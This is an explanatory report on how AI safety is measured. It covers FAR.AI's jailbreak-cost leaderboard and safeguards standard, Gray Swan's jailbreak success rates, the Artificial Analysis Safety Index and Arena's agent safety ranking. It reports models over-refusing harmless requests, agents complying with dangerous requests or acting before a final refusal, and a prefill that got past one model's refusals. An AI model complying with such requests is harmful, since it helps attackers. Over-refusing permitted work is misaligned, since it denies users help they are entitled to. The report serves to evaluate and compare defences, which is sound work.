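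Along with the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards, a set of attacks that any frontier model should withstand. It includes only attacks that other developers' deployed defences already stop, so the developer of a model that falls short could have fixed the weakness with known methods. A model that passes may still be open to other attacks, and because the standard builds on existing defences, it will tend to lag behind new ones. FAR.AI suggests that governments could require the standard when they buy AI systems, or use it to decide which models to test more closely.

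FAR.AI also argues that security depends on the weakest capable model available, since an attacker refused by one can try another. The strong defenses of Claude and GPT therefore protect the public less than you would expect from their scores, as long as Grok costs $58 to break.

Gray Swan, a security company that also tests models for Anthropic, covers newer models in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which estimates the chance that a single jailbreak attempt succeeds. For requests about chemical weapons, it reported 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. If attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in ten would be about 44% for the Google model and 13% for OpenAI's. Real attempts are rarely independent, so these figures only roughly illustrate how small rates build up. Gray Swan's estimates measure something different from FAR.AI's costs, so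 comparing the two does not show whether Google has improved since Gemini 3.1 Pro.

### Comparing open and closed models

The Artificial Analysis Safety Index, launched on 1 December 2026, covers both open and closed models. *Toward a safer future* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) describes the index's five evaluations. Four adapt the public tests FORTRESS, CyberSecEval, Iris Safety and OR-Bench. The fifth, AA-Safety-Adversarial, is the company's own and tests whether models still refuse under common adversarial techniques.

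The requests concern harms that almost everyone condemns. The company left out subjects such as bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter of judgement, and others such as data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. For each type of harm, the index includes both harmful and harmless requests. The score combines the share of harmful requests a model refuses with the share of harmless ones it answers, and gives more weight to the refusals.

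The weighting affects how much a model gains from excessive caution. If, for example, the score were a weighted average with two thirds of the weight on refusals, a model that refused everything would score 67%. One that refused 90% of harmful requests and answered 60% of harmless ones would score 80%. The penalty for refusing everything would be limited, so a customer choosing a model would want to see both parts of the score.

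Artificial Analysis tests closed models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services apply, and runs open-weight models locally without any safety classifiers. It aims to reproduce what a motivated attacker would do, and this setup is realistic for a downloaded model because the attacker would leave the filters out. But a closed model's score reflects its filters as well as its refusals, while an open model's score reflects only its refusals. The index therefore doesn't show how well protected a company would likely be if it ran an open model behind its own classifiers.

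Whitehead (2026), in *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, reported a similar divide among leading models acting as autonomous agents, with open-weight models doing worst. Anyone publishing such a ranking needs to state whether the open models ran with filters, because the gap could come from the models, the systems around them or both.

### How open models differ from one another

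A comparison among open models avoids that problem. Arena, a company best known for ranking models by users' votes, released its first safety ranking of agents on 3 December 2026. According to 凤凰网's *首份AI智能体安全榜出炉* (2026), a Chinese news report, Arena took 735 dangerous requests involving cyberattacks, fraud and invasions of privacy from 180,000 real conversations. Each of 15 open-weight models attempted every request five times in an offline environment, and other AI models judged whether the model had helped.

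On average, the models complied in about 15% of runs. Inkling 2 Small, from the US company Thinking Machines, did so in 3.6%, Kimi K3.1 Pro in 8.4% and MiniMax M3.1 Flash in 44.2%. All 15 models have public weights, so openness alone can't explain this range.

Repeating a request helped the attacker. MiniMax's model complied at least once in five runs on 68.3% of requests. The figure would have been about 95% if every request had had the same 44.2% chance of succeeding on each run. As in the February study of prefills, a model tends to comply repeatedly with some requests and consistently refuse others.

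Arena also found that agents complied 26.9% of the time when their first move was to use a tool, but only 2.1% of the time when they first replied in words. This resembles chat models, where the opening of a reply does much to determine the rest. However, a model that is going to refuse will usually start with words anyway, so the first move may not cause the difference. Forcing the same model to begin each way would test this. In 29.5% of cases, the model refused in the end but had already taken an action, so a final refusal does not show that an agent did no harm.

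凤凰网 notes that the ranking is a preview and that no human pressed the models further after they refused. Arena plans to test closed models in the same way. A model can do well on ordinary requests and still have little protection against a prefill. For example, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the second-lowest compliance rate of the 15 models in Arena's results so far, but a month earlier FAR.AI had reported in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards* that a short prefill could overcome nearly all its refusals.
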